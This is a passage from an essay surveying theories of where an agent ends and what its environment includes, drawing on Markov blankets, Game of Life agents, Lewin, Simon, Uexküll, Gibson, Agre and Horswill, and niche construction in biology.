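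*Multiscale integration* calls this formalism "a principled account of what constitutes a system, and what does not". The paper identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane, which the cell must keep rebuilding to avoid dissolving into its surroundings. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argued that every living system has a Markov blanket and that smaller blankets can assemble into larger ones, from single cells up to a whole human being.

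If these claims are right, an organism's own activity determines where it ends, so nobody has to decide. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the claims go well beyond the mathematics. They call a set of variables that separates others in somebody's model a *Pearl blanket*, and a supposed boundary in the world a *Friston blanket*. In their view, Pearl blankets were features of a model, like the contour lines on a map, and free-energy theorists started treating them as features of the world, like rivers, without giving a reason.

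They examine in detail a simulation that Friston published in 2013 and that many later papers rely on. Particles move through a thick fluid and affect one another at short range, by ordinary mechanical forces and by electrochemical ones, though a third of them cannot affect others electrochemically. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Draw a network with a link wherever one particle affects another electrochemically.
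2. Pick the eight most densely connected particles and call them internal.
3. Find their blanket. It contains the particles that affect them, the particles they affect, and any other particles that affect those.
4. Call everything else external.
5. Within the blanket, call a particle sensory if external particles affect it, and active otherwise.

The blanket particles form a ring around the internal ones, like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that several modelling decisions went into this picture. The modellers chose eight internal particles, and a different cut-off would have given more or fewer. They also left the mechanical forces out of the network, and a different threshold for a link would have produced a different network. The ring is also to be expected, because particles that interact only at short range will mostly have their neighbours in their blanket. The simulation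 shows that a blanket can look like a membrane once someone has chosen the inside, but not that the particles' dynamics determine what counts as inside.

Another of their examples concerns the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in the patient's spine fire, and so can a command from the patient's own brain. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket has to contain the spinal neurons it affects and anything else that affects those neurons. This is because, once we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the brain gave a command. The hammer is therefore part of the patient's blanket, although nobody would count it as part of the patient's surface. The hammer stays in the blanket even if the spinal neurons are moved to the inside, since it still affects them directly. A third person's kick, which moves the leg mechanically,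 then joins the blanket too.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "naive" use of Markov blankets. A defender could reject the example, because Friston's later versions define blankets for processes that have settled into a steady state, and a single tap on the knee is not such a process. Bruineberg and colleagues' more general objection is harder to answer. Whether two variables are independent given a third depends on which variables the model includes, and a scientist chooses those to suit a question and the available data. They argue that someone needs a reason to prefer a model before using it to locate an organism's boundary, and that the blanket may then add little.

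One response is to count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that researchers have described the Earth's climate, enzyme reactions and the Watt governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine, in these terms. The restricted set therefore still includes far more than living or thinking things.

The published replies disagree about how far the criticism goes. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but treat it as a continuum rather than the sharp break that Bruineberg and colleagues describe. They argue that a modeller can start with a blanket as a mere tool and then add mechanisms, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, until the model amounts to a real claim about a boundary. The blanket still helps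 to specify the part of the model that concerns the boundary. This is a sensible account of how models improve, but it concedes a good deal. Most of the evidence for the membrane comes from the added mechanisms, and Bruineberg and colleagues had already suggested that the interesting conclusions might depend on additional assumptions.

Other commentators wanted the criticism to go further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that Friston blankets would not serve the purposes their proponents intend, even if everyone accepted them as a theoretical construct. Spector and Graham (2022) objected that the free energy principle, as the article presents it, does not identify the variables, large-scale or small-scale, needed to understand the brain. In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, by contrast, Kiefer and Hohwy challenged Bruineberg and colleagues' view of Markov blankets.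 Hohwy had earlier equated an agent with the states inside its blanket and held that the agent disappears if the blanket breaks down.

### An agent as a patch of the world

One way to avoid blankets' dependence on a statistical model is to start from the world's own rules. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) did this for a large class of artificial worlds. A state of such a world assigns a symbol to every cell, with all but finitely many cells blank. The world is *universal*, meaning its rules can carry out any computation, and *local*, meaning every cell changes by the same rule and its next state depends on only finitely many cells.

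Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless square grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A cell's next state therefore depends only on the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Its state two steps ahead also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, which affect the neighbours' states after one step.

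Lewandowski and colleagues define the boundary of a set of cells *at horizon k* as a set of further cells whose present states, together with those of the set itself, are enough to determine the set's states k steps later. In the Game of Life, the boundary of a single cell contains (2k + 1)² − 1 cells. The same arithmetic works for a larger patch:

| Steps ahead | Boundary of one cell | Boundary of a 10-by-10 patch |
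|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 |
| 10 | 440 | 800 |

One step ahead, the patch's boundary is a thin ring less than half the patch's size, but ten steps ahead it is eight times the patch's size. The thickness of a boundary in this sense therefore depends on how far ahead someone wants to determine what happens inside it.

In this theory, an agent is an *automaton* implemented by the world's own rules. It has a finite set of internal cells, some input cells and some output cells. One rule determines its next internal state from its current internal state and input, and another determines its output. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that if the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells at some horizon k, everything that can affect the agent's internal state over those k steps has to show up in its input. They also proved that the world is then, relative to the agent,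 a partially observable Markov decision process whose states are the states of the whole grid. The agent observes its input cells, acts through its output cells, and follows a policy with memory.

This result recovers the usual picture of an agent with inputs and outputs from a world that did not start with any. The value of k can be read as the number of steps the world needs to carry out one step of the automaton, which may be more than one.

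The theory also explains why an agent is always smaller and less capable than its world. A patch of 100 cells has at most 2¹⁰⁰ internal states. If its input stays the same, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because it runs out of states for counting open brackets. The world as a whole can, since it can carry out any computation and has no limit on how many cells it uses. Adding cells to the agent raises its limit but does not remove it. The agent also needs some minimum number of cells and may need several of the world's steps for each of its own, so it generally cannot follow the world at the world's level of detail or speed.

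Earlier researchers had often imposed a limit on the agent, for instance by capping its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the agent's place in the world, and argue that such an agent does best if it keeps adapting. They measure this continued adaptation with *interactivity*, which is how much shorter the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour becomes when it can use the agent's past behaviour. Behaviour scores highly if it is complex but predictable from past behaviour. In their experiment, networks with only linear layers sustained interactivity, but it collapsed in networks with a common nonlinear element (the ReLU). The agent observed only its own actions, so the result is about learning methods and does not test the account of the boundary.

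Like the Markov blanket account, this account does not determine what counts as internal. Every finite set of cells in one of these worlds has a boundary, whether it contains a working machine or random debris, and the theorem begins with an automaton whose internal cells someone has already specified. The account is still a real advance on Markov blankets, because once those cells and a horizon are given, the world's rules fix which other cells matter, and no modeller can change that by collecting different data.

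Movement makes an agent's boundary harder to define. A glider in the Game of Life keeps its shape while it crosses the grid, so it eventually occupies none of the cells it started in. A definition that ties an agent to a fixed set of cells would then no longer pick out the glider. Orseau and Ring expected agents to drift, and could follow one only by using the score to specify which part of the world counted.

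### Causal tests and their variables

A search for agents can also use experiments. Pearl's work on causes relies on manipulating one variable and seeing which others change. In the chain A–B–C–D–E, all the probabilities given earlier are the same whether influence runs from A towards E or from E towards A, so every Markov blanket is the same too. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by forcing C to be 1. If influence runs from A towards E, this makes D and E more likely to be 1 and leaves the probabilities for A and B unchanged. If it runs the other way, only the probabilities for A and B change.

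This matters for agents because they act, and a statistical separation does not show which side is acting. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that anyone who intervenes in the world has to represent their own boundary and their relation to what lies beyond it, or they cannot work out what their actions caused. It concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". By this argument, agents need boundaries to reason about causes, but those boundaries are part of the agent's picture of the world rather than the world itself.

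An experiment can also test whether something acts for the sake of a result. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. In a causal model that contains only the thermostat, the heater and the temperature, the thermostat's rule does not respond to the change in what its actions do, which suggests that the thermostat isn't aiming at anything. But suppose the model also includes the factory that designs thermostats. If the designers there learn about the rewiring, they will give the next thermostats the opposite rule. The rule now responds to the change, which is a reason to think there is an agent somewhere in the system.

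Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on chosen variables in *Discovering Agents*, and Abel and colleagues cite it in support of their own view. The dependence is limited to the choice of variables. Once someone has fixed them, experiments determine which variables affect which, and an observer's preferences do not affect the answer.

### Where this view and the view of the boundary as a choice part

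Both sides can accept that the boundary at horizon k is a matter of fact once the variables and what counts as inside are fixed. They disagree about whether some boundary stays privileged when someone describes the system differently.

In the Game of Life, some redescriptions change the boundary only slightly. If someone tracks two-by-two blocks instead of single cells, the next state of a block depends on the 12 cells around it, which lie in the eight neighbouring blocks. The boundary in the new description is therefore eight blocks, or 32 cells, which makes it thicker but leaves it in the same place. Other redescriptions are much more disruptive. Someone could replace each cell with a variable that records whether it matches a cell a thousand columns away. This loses no information as long as only finitely many cells are alive, but a compact patch no longer corresponds to a small group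 of variables with a ring of neighbours around it.

Someone who thinks the world fixes the boundary will reply that the scrambled description is a bad one, because influence spreads locally from cell to cell in the original but not in the scrambled version. Someone who thinks the boundary is a choice will call the preference for local descriptions another prior commitment. But the rules of the Game of Life are local whatever anyone prefers, so the first reply has some force. It supports treating one way of describing the grid as privileged, but a further argument is needed to show that one patch of the grid is privileged as the agent.

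Such an argument is most promising for a living cell. A chemist tracking concentrations and a physicist tracking molecules would both find that conditions change abruptly at the membrane, which the cell itself maintains. The argument is much less promising for a mind. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Anderson on the idea that a mind's boundary lies at the last cause before the brain. Someone who starts at the retina can always find a closer cause, such as the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate, so each more detailed description moves the boundary further in.

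## The view that the environment is everything that affects the agent, near or far

People who agree about where an agent ends can still disagree about how far its environment extends. Agre and Horswill, with their telephone example, count something as part of the environment if it affects the agent, however far away it is. They add that the environment determines the effects of the agent's actions. Something can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and psychologists were already arguing about the difference half a century earlier.

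### Regions and paths

In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), Kurt Lewin wanted to derive a person's behaviour from the person and the situation together. He used the term *life space* for all the facts that determine someone's behaviour at a given moment. His test for what belongs to it was "What is real is what has effects." A small child playing in the garden behaves differently when his mother is at home than when she is out, so her whereabouts belong to his life space even when he is not thinking about her.

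Such effects do not depend on distance in any regular way, so Lewin turned to topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how regions connect, regardless of their size. In topology, a drop of water and the Earth are equivalent. He drew situations as maps of regions, with paths between them and boundaries that are easy or hard to cross. A sixteen-year-old who wants to become a physician has several regions between him and his goal: the college entrance examinations, college, medical school, an internship and setting up a practice. Passing the examinations brings him one region closer without changing his physical location.

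Another of Lewin's examples is a prisoner, who can move about in his cell and, at certain hours, in a corridor, a workroom and a courtyard. He can also reach his family and friends by letter and use his remaining legal rights. The prison wall stops his body but not his letters, and Lewin concluded that a region has a definite boundary only with respect to a particular kind of process. He thought distance had meaning in a life space, since the boy does get closer to being a physician, but knew of no way to measure it.

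### Food behind a door

Lewin also mentions a telephone, but for nearly the opposite purpose to Agre and Horswill's. A ringing telephone is one of his examples of an influence from *outside* the life space. Another is a stranger who walks in on a man writing a letter. The man would have behaved differently if he had known the stranger was coming, but he did not know, so the stranger was not part of his life space until the door opened.

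In a 1943 chapter of *Field Theory in Social Science*, Lewin applied the same reasoning to an animal in a maze. Food behind doors at the far end, where the animal can neither see nor smell it, is not part of its life space. The animal will set off if it expects food there, whether or not any is there. Lewin was replying to Egon Brunswik, who had objected that the life space begins after perception and ends before behaviour. He answered that perception and action occur in a boundary zone of the life space and are therefore part of psychology, but he still excluded the unperceived food from the life space.

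Brunswik's own approach put objects like the food at the centre. He and Edward Tolman had set it out in *The Organism and the Causal Texture of the Environment* (1935). An organism has to deal with *distal* objects, such as food or a predator, through near cues that are not fully reliable. For example, a 2-metre tree 10 metres away makes an image on the retina the same size as that of a 4-metre tree 20 metres away. Only the light reaches the animal's body, but the animal has to climb the tree. The same uncertainty affects action, because an animal controls its own movements much better than their distant results.

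An organism can compensate for unreliable cues by combining them. If each of three cues is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. How well this works depends on how the cues are related to the objects in the animal's surroundings. This helps explain why Brunswik, as Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed* describes, wanted experiments to reflect the range of information available in real life and doubted that results from tightly controlled laboratories would apply elsewhere.

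Lewin and Brunswik were partly answering different questions. The life space may be enough to predict which way the animal in the maze will run, but judging whether running that way is adaptive requires knowing where the food is. Agre and Horswill want to explain what makes behaviour adaptive, so they have to take the food into account. Their second condition includes it because its position determines what the animal gets by running.

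### A graph of influences

A graph can replace metres as the measure of distance. In a graph for a translator who works at home, one dot stands for her and one for each other thing under consideration. An arrow runs from one dot to another if a change in the first can change the second without going through any other dot. Something is near her if only a few arrows separate it from her.

| | Distance from the translator | Links to the translator |
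|---|---|---|
| A neighbour behind a thick wall, whom she has never met or heard | 3 metres | No path |
| A colleague who telephones her with work | 8,000 kilometres | 1 |
| The colleague's client | 8,000 kilometres | 2 |

The number of links depends on which dots the graph includes. If it includes the telephone exchange, the colleague is two links away instead of one, though nothing in the world has changed. Giving each arrow a strength partly solves this problem. An arrow's strength is the size of the change at its head for each unit of change at its tail, and a chain's strength is the product of the strengths of its arrows. If the colleague's influence has strength 0.5 and the exchange passes it on unaltered, the chain through the exchange still has strength 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

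Multiplying the strengths of the links also shows how influence fades along a chain. Three links of 0.1 each give 0.001, so it takes a change of 1,000 units at the far end to change the agent by 1. But three links of 0.9 give 0.729, more than seven times the strength of a single link of 0.1, so something three links away can matter much more than something one link away. Weak chains can also add up to a strong influence. If a rumour reaches the translator's business through a thousand separate chains of strength 0.001, all acting in the same direction, their total strength is 1.

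### Distance in time

Lewin imagines himself sitting under a tree in the rain and asking why he isn't getting wet. One answer describes where the leaves are and how the drops are falling. Another is that his grandfather planted the tree and looked after it in poor soil, and that a plan for a road that would have required cutting it down was abandoned last year. Lewin considers both answers legitimate but insists that only the present situation can affect present events. His grandfather's work helps keep him dry only through its effect on the tree as it is now. The corridor model described earlier makes the same assumption, because its next state depends only on the current state and the action.

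The past can still be evidence about a present that is hard to inspect. To find out whether an attic floor will bear a certain weight, someone can study the blueprints and ask whether the architect was dependable. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, Lewin prefers to test the floor itself, because insects may have weakened the wood since the house was built.

He treats the future in the same way, by counting a person's present expectations. He cites M. L. Farber's finding that a prisoner's suffering depended more on when he expected to be released, perhaps five years ahead, than on how pleasant his current work was. This approach leaves out late consequences that nobody expects. If the translator's chair is slowly damaging her back, that is a reason to call her working habits maladaptive, even if she will suspect nothing for ten years. Agre and Horswill's criterion includes such consequences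 because they affect her life, but it does not include everything that she affects. If she plants a tree that will shelter a stranger eighty years from now, the stranger will not affect her life, so he matters to whether her behaviour is adaptive only if her goal includes sheltering people like him.

### Nearly everything has some effect

The neighbour with no link to the translator was an idealisation. A real neighbour heats his flat, which slightly warms her wall, and probably draws water from the same main. Every object with mass attracts every other, so even a distant star has some effect on her. If any effect is enough, her environment is everything in the world except her, and the fact that something belongs to it is no reason to study that thing.

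Heider (1939), who with Grace Heider had translated Lewin's book, made the related point that there are infinitely many ways to specify an event. We can describe a flock of birds as flying over a green field or as flying southward, and a river as running towards the sea or towards the next lower level of the ground. But only a few of these ways give a simple description of what happens. Someone who defines the environment as everything that affects the agent likewise needs a way to leave out most of those influences.

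### Weak links between clusters

Simon described *nearly decomposable* systems in his 1962 essay on the architecture of complexity. As *Complex systems* (2011) explains the term, the parts of such a system affect one another, but these effects are small relative to the workings of the whole. Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. Simon's example, which Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises, is heat moving between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

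In an invented example, one room has two cubicles, at 26 and 22 degrees, and the room next to it has two more, at 18 and 14. The temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every minute, but the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by only 1 per cent a minute.

| Time | Difference between cubicles in one room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
|---|---|---|
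| Start | 4 degrees | 8 degrees |
| 5 minutes | 0.125 degrees | 7.6 degrees |
| 5 hours | Practically none | 0.4 degrees |

Someone who ignores the second room will be wrong about the first room's average by 0.2 degrees after five minutes, and by 3.8 degrees after five hours. Even then, only the second room's average matters, not which of its cubicles started out warmer.

This reply is a good one because the strengths of the links are facts about the building. It also does not bring distance back in, since the separation comes from the walls. Dunivin, in a handout on Simon's essay, notes that spatial closeness may not be the most useful way to describe how systems are related. Agre and Horswill rely on a similar idea when they divide everyday activity into separate tasks. They warn that distance does not guarantee independence, because someone who uses up the supplies in one place can no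 longer take them to another.

The reply holds only if weak links stay weak. A commentary on Simon, also called *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon only hopes these matter less than the others. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds the problem of non-linear causes, where a small difference can have a large effect. A disturbance of 0.001 that doubles at every step is larger than 1 after ten steps. There is also some reason to check for clusters instead of assuming them, since Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, sees a tendency in Simon's work to elevate hierarchy and organisation over markets. Foss reports that Agre later traced the 1962 essay to Simon's criticism of general systems theory, which had put self-organisation first.

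Even where the clusters are real, someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Once an engineer has chosen a tolerance, the building determines how long the second room can be ignored, which is about 28 minutes for a tolerance of 1 degree and about two and a half minutes for 0.1 degrees.

### The span of the task

A time limit can also reduce the environment directly, by excluding whatever cannot affect the agent before its task is over. In the Game of Life, this boundary is exact, because the set of cells that can affect a patch grows by a known amount with each step. On Earth, the corresponding limit is the speed of light, which excludes almost nothing. Light covers 8,000 kilometres in less than three hundredths of a second and reaches Earth from the Sun in a little over eight minutes.

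A useful limit therefore has to depend on the delays in the actual links. Suppose the translator has an hour to finish a page and her publisher communicates only by letter, which takes a week. Nothing the publisher decides during that hour can affect the page, but a letter posted last week might arrive in the next ten minutes. So the limit excludes new events at the far end of a slow link, but not effects already on their way.

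Whoever describes the task chooses its length, at least in part. Lewin describes a woman at a loom in a noisy factory, shortly before lunch. A thread has broken. Her husband has been out of work for a year and a half, their two-year-old has been seriously ill, and his parents have offered to take the child to live with them in the country. A psychologist might need to know little more than the loom and the last few minutes to explain how she mends the thread, but would need all of this to explain what she decides about the child. Lewin wrote that the problem under study determines how much to include.

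In *Field Theory in Social Science*, Lewin makes a similar point with a single speech sound. Someone saying "a" may be in the middle of the word "can", and the word may be part of a politician's retreat from an untenable position. An observer can identify the sound in a moment, but has to watch for longer and take in more of the surroundings to recognise the retreat.

This reply is a larger concession than Simon's. It specifies how far the environment extends for each task but not for the agent as such, and the woman at the loom has both problems on the same morning. The larger situation also affects her during a short task. Lewin observed that her life at home affected her state, and through that her reactions at work, even when she had stopped thinking about it.

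### Features that change the best policy

Under a stricter rule, a feature is part of the environment only if changing it changes which policy is best. Suppose the translator can do a job tonight or tomorrow, and would rather have the evening off. The numbers measure how good each result is for her.

| Situation | Work tonight | Work tomorrow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected, with the file due on Friday | 6 | 8 | Tomorrow |
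| The colleague moves the deadline to early tomorrow | 6 | 0 | Tonight |
| The client cuts the fee | 2 | 4 | Tomorrow |
| The neighbour paints his hall | 6 | 8 | Tomorrow |

By this rule, the colleague's deadline belongs to the translator's environment and the neighbour's hall does not, which seems right. The food in the maze belongs to the animal's environment too, since moving it to another arm changes which route is best, whether or not the animal knows it has moved. But the rule excludes the translator's fee, although cutting it costs her more than the evening off is worth to her. The rule therefore abandons the original idea that someone's environment includes whatever has consequences for their life, and includes only what bears on the choice between policies.

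The result also depends on which policies are available. If she can turn the job down, and doing so is worth 5 to her in every situation, the cut in the fee makes refusing the best policy. The fee is now part of her environment, though neither the fee nor its effects on her have changed.

Backups cause a different problem for a test that changes one feature at a time. Suppose two bridges cross a river, and driving beats taking the ferry as long as either bridge is open. Closing one bridge does not change the best policy, so the test excludes both bridges, even though closing both would make the ferry best. The obvious fix is to count a feature if changing it would change the best policy in *some* possible situation. This includes the bridges, but it also brings back the neighbour, who might one day leave the gas on. Someone then has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to consider.

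Agre and Horswill use a related but more demanding test in their formal work. A *projection* maps the full states of an environment to states with fewer distinctions. For the corridor robot, suppose a state includes both the office it is at and whether the lights are on, and a projection drops the lights. They call the projection a *simple reduction* if acting and then dropping the lights always has the same result as dropping the lights and then acting. A policy that solves the smaller problem also solves the full one, as long as the goal does not depend on the lights.

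If the robot cannot move in the dark, this projection fails the test, because the effect of "move down" now depends on the lights. It fails even if the robot only has to stay where it is, although the best policy is then the same in the light and in the dark. The projection test needs no payoffs, but it depends on a list of actions and may keep features that make no difference to the best policy. The payoff rule excludes more features, but applying it requires knowing how each policy would do if the feature were different. A positive theory of the environment is supposed to provide much of that knowledge, so a researcher who uses the payoff rule cannot settle how far the environment extends before finding out what it is like.

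## The view that each agent has an environment of its own

The translator's fee became part of her environment once she was able to refuse the job, although nothing outside her had changed. If that is right, what an agent's environment contains depends partly on the agent's abilities. Some biologists, psychologists and computer scientists go further and define an environment relative to the creature that lives in it. On their view, two creatures in the same place can have different environments, and a survey of the place in metres and degrees describes neither environment.

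### The tick's world

A female tick waits at the tip of a twig for a meal. She has no eyes and finds her way up using her light-sensitive skin. When a mammal passes below, she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and lets go. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and burrows in to drink. The mammal's colour and the birdsong overhead make no difference to what she does.

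Jakob von Uexküll's *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) builds a general theory on cases like this. An animal's perception world is everything it perceives, and its effect world is everything it brings about. Together they form a closed unit, the animal's *Umwelt* (German for "environment"). Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. A biologist needs to know that butyric acid acts as a sign for the tick and that most other things do not, but not how the acid smells to the tick.

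Part of the theory is measurable. Ernst Heinrich Weber touched people's skin with the two points of a compass. On the nape of the neck, people could clearly feel both points when they were a little more than a centimetre apart. As he moved the compass down the back with the same gap, the points seemed to draw together until they felt like one. Eyes have a similar limit. An eye with fewer visual elements distinguishes fewer places, so a fly must see a coarser world than a human does.

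All of this is compatible with a single world from which each animal takes a selection. Uexküll calls an animal's environment "a piece cut out of its surroundings". But he adds that these surroundings are our own human environment, and that it is an illusion to believe in a single world containing all living things. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, describes Umwelten as worlds of subjective experience, private and unique to each creature. The measurable part of the theory does not need the denial of a single world and fits badly with it. Weber could discover that two compass points feel like one only because he knew there were two. Uexküll could answer that the compass belongs to Weber's Umwelt, but then it is hard to say what a tick has missed when it drops at the right smell but lands on the ground.

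### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson agreed that an environment depends on the animal, but rejected the idea that each animal has a private world. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, he coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure these properties in standard units, but whether the surface supports an animal also depends on the animal's size and weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse.

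Gibson gives the example of a five-inch cube, which a person can grasp in one hand, and a ten-inch cube, which is too wide. An object is graspable only if the distance between its opposite sides is less than the span of the hand. A child whose hand spans four inches can grasp neither cube. So the affordance depends on the width of the cube and the span of the hand. Anyone can measure both with a ruler, without knowing how the cube appears to the child.

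Affordances also do not change with an animal's needs. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka argued that a postbox attracts someone only when they have a letter to post. Gibson answered that the attraction may be temporary, but the box always affords posting letters. Affordances therefore differ from Lewin's life space, which changes with a person's needs and expectations.

An animal can be wrong about affordances because they do not depend on how things seem. In an experiment, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. The glass would have held an infant, but many infants patted it and would not crawl onto it. Adults make the opposite mistake when they walk into a closed glass door.

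Gibson uses "environment" ambiguously, as Baggs and Chemero pointed out and McGann (2020) discusses in *Convergently Emergent*. Sometimes he means an environment shared by all animals with similar bodies, and sometimes one unique to an individual with its own history of learning. Baggs and Chemero suggest reserving "umwelt" for the individual one. The difference matters whenever an affordance depends on skill. Gibson notes that a lake affords swimming only to an animal equipped for it by nature or by learning, so two people with similar bodies on the same shore can have different affordances.

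### A cat and a cook in one kitchen

Agre and Horswill describe an agent's environment more in terms of its habits than its body. In one of their comparisons, a cat and a person share a kitchen, but the cupboards, the window sill and the space under a chair have different significance for each of them. Anatomy could explain that difference, but it could not explain why, in their other comparison, a kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef than for a mechanic, since either of them could grasp any of the pans. They took the term "lifeworld" from the phenomenological sociology of Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann, where it means the familiar world of everyday life, described in terms of the differences that matter to a particular way of living.

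Their example of a hospital shows what such a description includes. Staff need to know which objects are sterile, but they cannot see sterility, so they rely on customs. A tongue depressor wrapped in paper counts as clean, and one in the bin counts as dirty. Staff wash their hands and disinfect surfaces whether or not anyone has found germs, and they would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while. A nurse can rely on the paper wrapper only because other people keep up these practices, so the practices are part of the nurse's lifeworld, along with the wood and the paper.

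Agre and Horswill say they differ from Gibson on two points. Gibson believed that animals perceive affordances directly, whereas Agre and Horswill believe that perception can be explained in causal terms. They also read Gibson as treating the categories of perception as essentially biological and innate, whereas they consider these categories cultural and emergent.

The difference over culture is smaller than they suggest. Gibson thought animals can perceive basic affordances, such as support, without much learning. But he also wrote that a postbox affords posting letters to people in a community with a postal system, and that everyone over six knows what it is for, which is something people have to learn. The difference over direct perception matters more to anyone building a robot. Gibson described patterns in light that an animal can use, such as the explosive magnification of a surface's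 texture just before a collision. A robot also needs a mechanism that responds to the pattern, and calling perception direct does not specify one.

Agre and Horswill acknowledge a limit to the idea of a lifeworld. It assumes that people use things in customary ways, but someone may pry open a lid with the handle of a spoon or fish acorns out of an exhaust duct with a pen. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, argues that no program can capture the open character of human existence, and that Agre was wrong to think he could program the everyday familiarity with tools that Martin Heidegger described. Whether or not Masís is right about programs, the spoon is a problem for anyone who equates the environment with the lifeworld, because its handle was rigid enough to lift a lid before anyone had a use for that, and a description of the kitchen's customs would have left this out.

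### Whether a niche can exist before its occupant

In biology, the same view challenges a standard account of adaptation. On that account, organisms face problems set by the outside world, such as how to move through water, and natural selection favours the organisms that solve them best. Selection shapes an organism to fit its *niche*, its place in nature, as a locksmith files a key to fit a lock. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, raise two difficulties for this account, one about definition and one about fact.

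Niches are hard to define because nobody can say what they are before organisms occupy them. The physical world can be divided into endless possible ways of life, some of which no animal follows. For example, no bird eats the leaves at the tops of trees, although many insects do, and no animal crawls on its belly, lays eggs and eats grass. Ecologists describe a bird's niche by listing what the bird eats, where it nests and how it courts, and these activities can hardly have existed before the bird.

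Gibson disagreed. He thought that an environment has unlimited possibilities, which existed before there were animals, and that some niches may still be empty. Both sides are partly right. Whether leaves would nourish a bird with a certain kind of gut is a fact even if no such bird has ever lived. But there are endlessly many such facts, and they do not make any one way of life a preset target for evolution.

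The best evidence that niches exist before the organisms that fill them is convergence, where unrelated species evolve similar forms. Australia has marsupial "wolves", "moles" and "rats" that look much like their placental counterparts elsewhere. Levins and Lewontin point out that Australia has no marsupial whales or bats, so niches are not inevitably filled. They also concede that convergence needs another explanation if niches do not exist independently of organisms, but they do not give one. Gibson's affordances could explain part of it, because animals of similar size that dig through similar soil face similar mechanical demands whatever their ancestry.

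The difficulty about fact is that organisms help to determine their own environments, and Levins and Lewontin describe several ways in which they do it:

- **They determine what is relevant.** A woodpecker uses a tree's bark and has no use for the stones at its base. A thrush that breaks snail shells on those stones has no use for the bark.
- **They alter the world.** Beavers make ponds, and over two billion years living things produced the oxygen that most animals now need.
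- **They turn one kind of signal into another.** An ant that forages only in the shade experiences a long spell of sunshine as hunger.
- **They change the pattern of variation.** Stored fat evens out an irregular food supply, and some cicadas somehow count thirteen or seventeen yearly cycles before they emerge.

In the first case, the organism affects only which parts of the world matter to it. A thrush does not make the stones or change how hard they are. A beaver does change the landscape, and other animals then have to live with its pond. Levins and Lewontin claim that organisms create their environments in all of these cases, which is literally true of the pond but not of the stones.

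### Organisms and surroundings that change each other

Lewontin also stated his view as a pair of equations, which Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, sets out. O stands for the organism, E for the environment and t for time:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Lewontin opposed the older view that the environment changes independently of the organism, in which the second equation is dE/dt = g(E). In his version, the organism also helps cause changes in the environment.

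Earthworms illustrate the difference. *Multiple routes to adaptation* describes how they have lived on land for millions of years but still have the physiology of their freshwater ancestors. They produce a lot of dilute urine, which ought to dry them out, but they survive by working the soil in ways that let them draw water into their bodies more easily.

Suppose that a scale of dryness runs from 0 to 8. The worm's body starts out suited to 0, and the soil is at 8. The gap can close in different ways:

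| What changes | Dryness the body suits at the end | Dryness of the soil at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worm | 8 | 8 |
| Both, at the same rate | 4 | 4 |
| Only the soil | 0 | 0 |

The fit is perfect in every row, so a biologist who saw only the last two columns could not tell from the fit whether the animal had adapted to the soil or the soil to the animal. Real earthworms are closer to the bottom row than the older picture suggests.

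Biologists call such activity *niche construction*. Odling-Smee, in *Niche Construction*, argues that many sources of natural selection exist partly because of what past and present generations of organisms have done. Few biologists would deny this about a beaver's dam, but they disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process as important as natural selection, as its advocates say. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), a collaboration between a prominent advocate and a team of sceptics, examines this question. The uncontroversial part is enough for the question of what an environment is. Some of the structures that make an organism's behaviour adaptive are there because of that behaviour, so a theory of the environment that left out the organism could not explain why they persist.

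### Three environments on one hillside

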